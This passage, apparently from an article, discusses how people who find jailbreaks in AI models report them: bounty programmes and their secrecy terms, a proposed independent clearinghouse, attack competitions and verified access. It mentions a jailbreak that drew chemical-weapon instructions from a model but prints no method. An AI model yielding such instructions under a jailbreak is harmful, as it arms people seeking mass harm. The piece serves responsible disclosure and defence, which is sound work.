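| OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction | accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | a chance of payment | only with the company's consent |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | anyone | a review of the report, but no payment | yes, after agreeing the timing |
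| Verified access | approved organisations | a model with fewer blocks | not applicable |

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) criticises the bounties for requiring secrecy. Anthropic's secrecy terms apply even to jailbreaks it has already fixed, and finders may not be free to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic also grades submissions by criteria that participants can't see. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, asked why anyone would sign such an agreement when they may not get paid. When OpenAI announced a bounty for GPT-5.5, a commenter on the forum Hacker News wrote that the subject interested him but "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask".

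Some secrecy is sensible, because a working jailbreak for help with chemical weapons could do great harm before the developer fixes it. But a permanent ban on discussing it denies many finders the credit they want most. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers keep the harmful answers and full prompts secret but be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Finders could then build a reputation without giving strangers a working method.

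Anthropic's cyber programme, which it opened after the Fable 5 suspension, comes closest to this. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can tell other affected companies and publish once the timing is settled. The same critics praise its openness but point out that it doesn't pay and covers only cyberattacks. Public credit may be enough for a hobbyist, but a professional who spends weeks on a jailbreak works unpaid for a very rich company, and a criminal buyer might pay for it.

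Elsewhere, finders often have no route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude them from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, and relies on feedback buttons inside its products. Users can't describe a method through these buttons and get no confirmation that anybody has read the report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, find jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from the better channels they propose. Still, finders who hear nothing from a company and get praise on a forum will probably take their next jailbreak to the forum.

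Competitions come closer to offering what people enjoy about a forum. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 public contests in attacking AI models, and the company has records of 8.5 million conversations from such testing. The company uses the attacks to test new models. Entrants can enjoy the puzzle and compete openly in a setting meant for attacking models. A newcomer might still learn that jailbreaking is normal, but might also learn that testing a model by invitation is different from using the result against someone.

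Verified access addresses a different motive. Professional network testers want a model that will help them, not credit for a jailbreak. If they can get one by proving who they are, they don't need a bypass, and others can no longer use their needs to justify sharing one. Mythos 5 works roughly this way, but only for selected organisations. Students and independent researchers may have equally good reasons for wanting access but nobody to vouch for them. Unauthorised people can also get in. Tom's Hardware reports that in April 2026 outsiders used information from a data breach to reach the restricted Mythos model.

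None of these options would appeal to everyone who supplies bypasses. The men who make sexual fakes for strangers on 4chan have nothing to report to a developer, and sellers would compare a bounty with what their customers pay. An advocate who thinks safeguards are wrong may see a bounty as payment for changing sides. The most promising candidates are people who enjoy finding bypasses and don't much mind whether the safeguard stays in place.

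Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreaks all year, grade them by public criteria, alert every affected company at once, and pay and credit the finder after a fix. Software security has had a coordinating body of this kind since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to that body. The tool can't make a company respond, so a finder who uses it may still get no answer.
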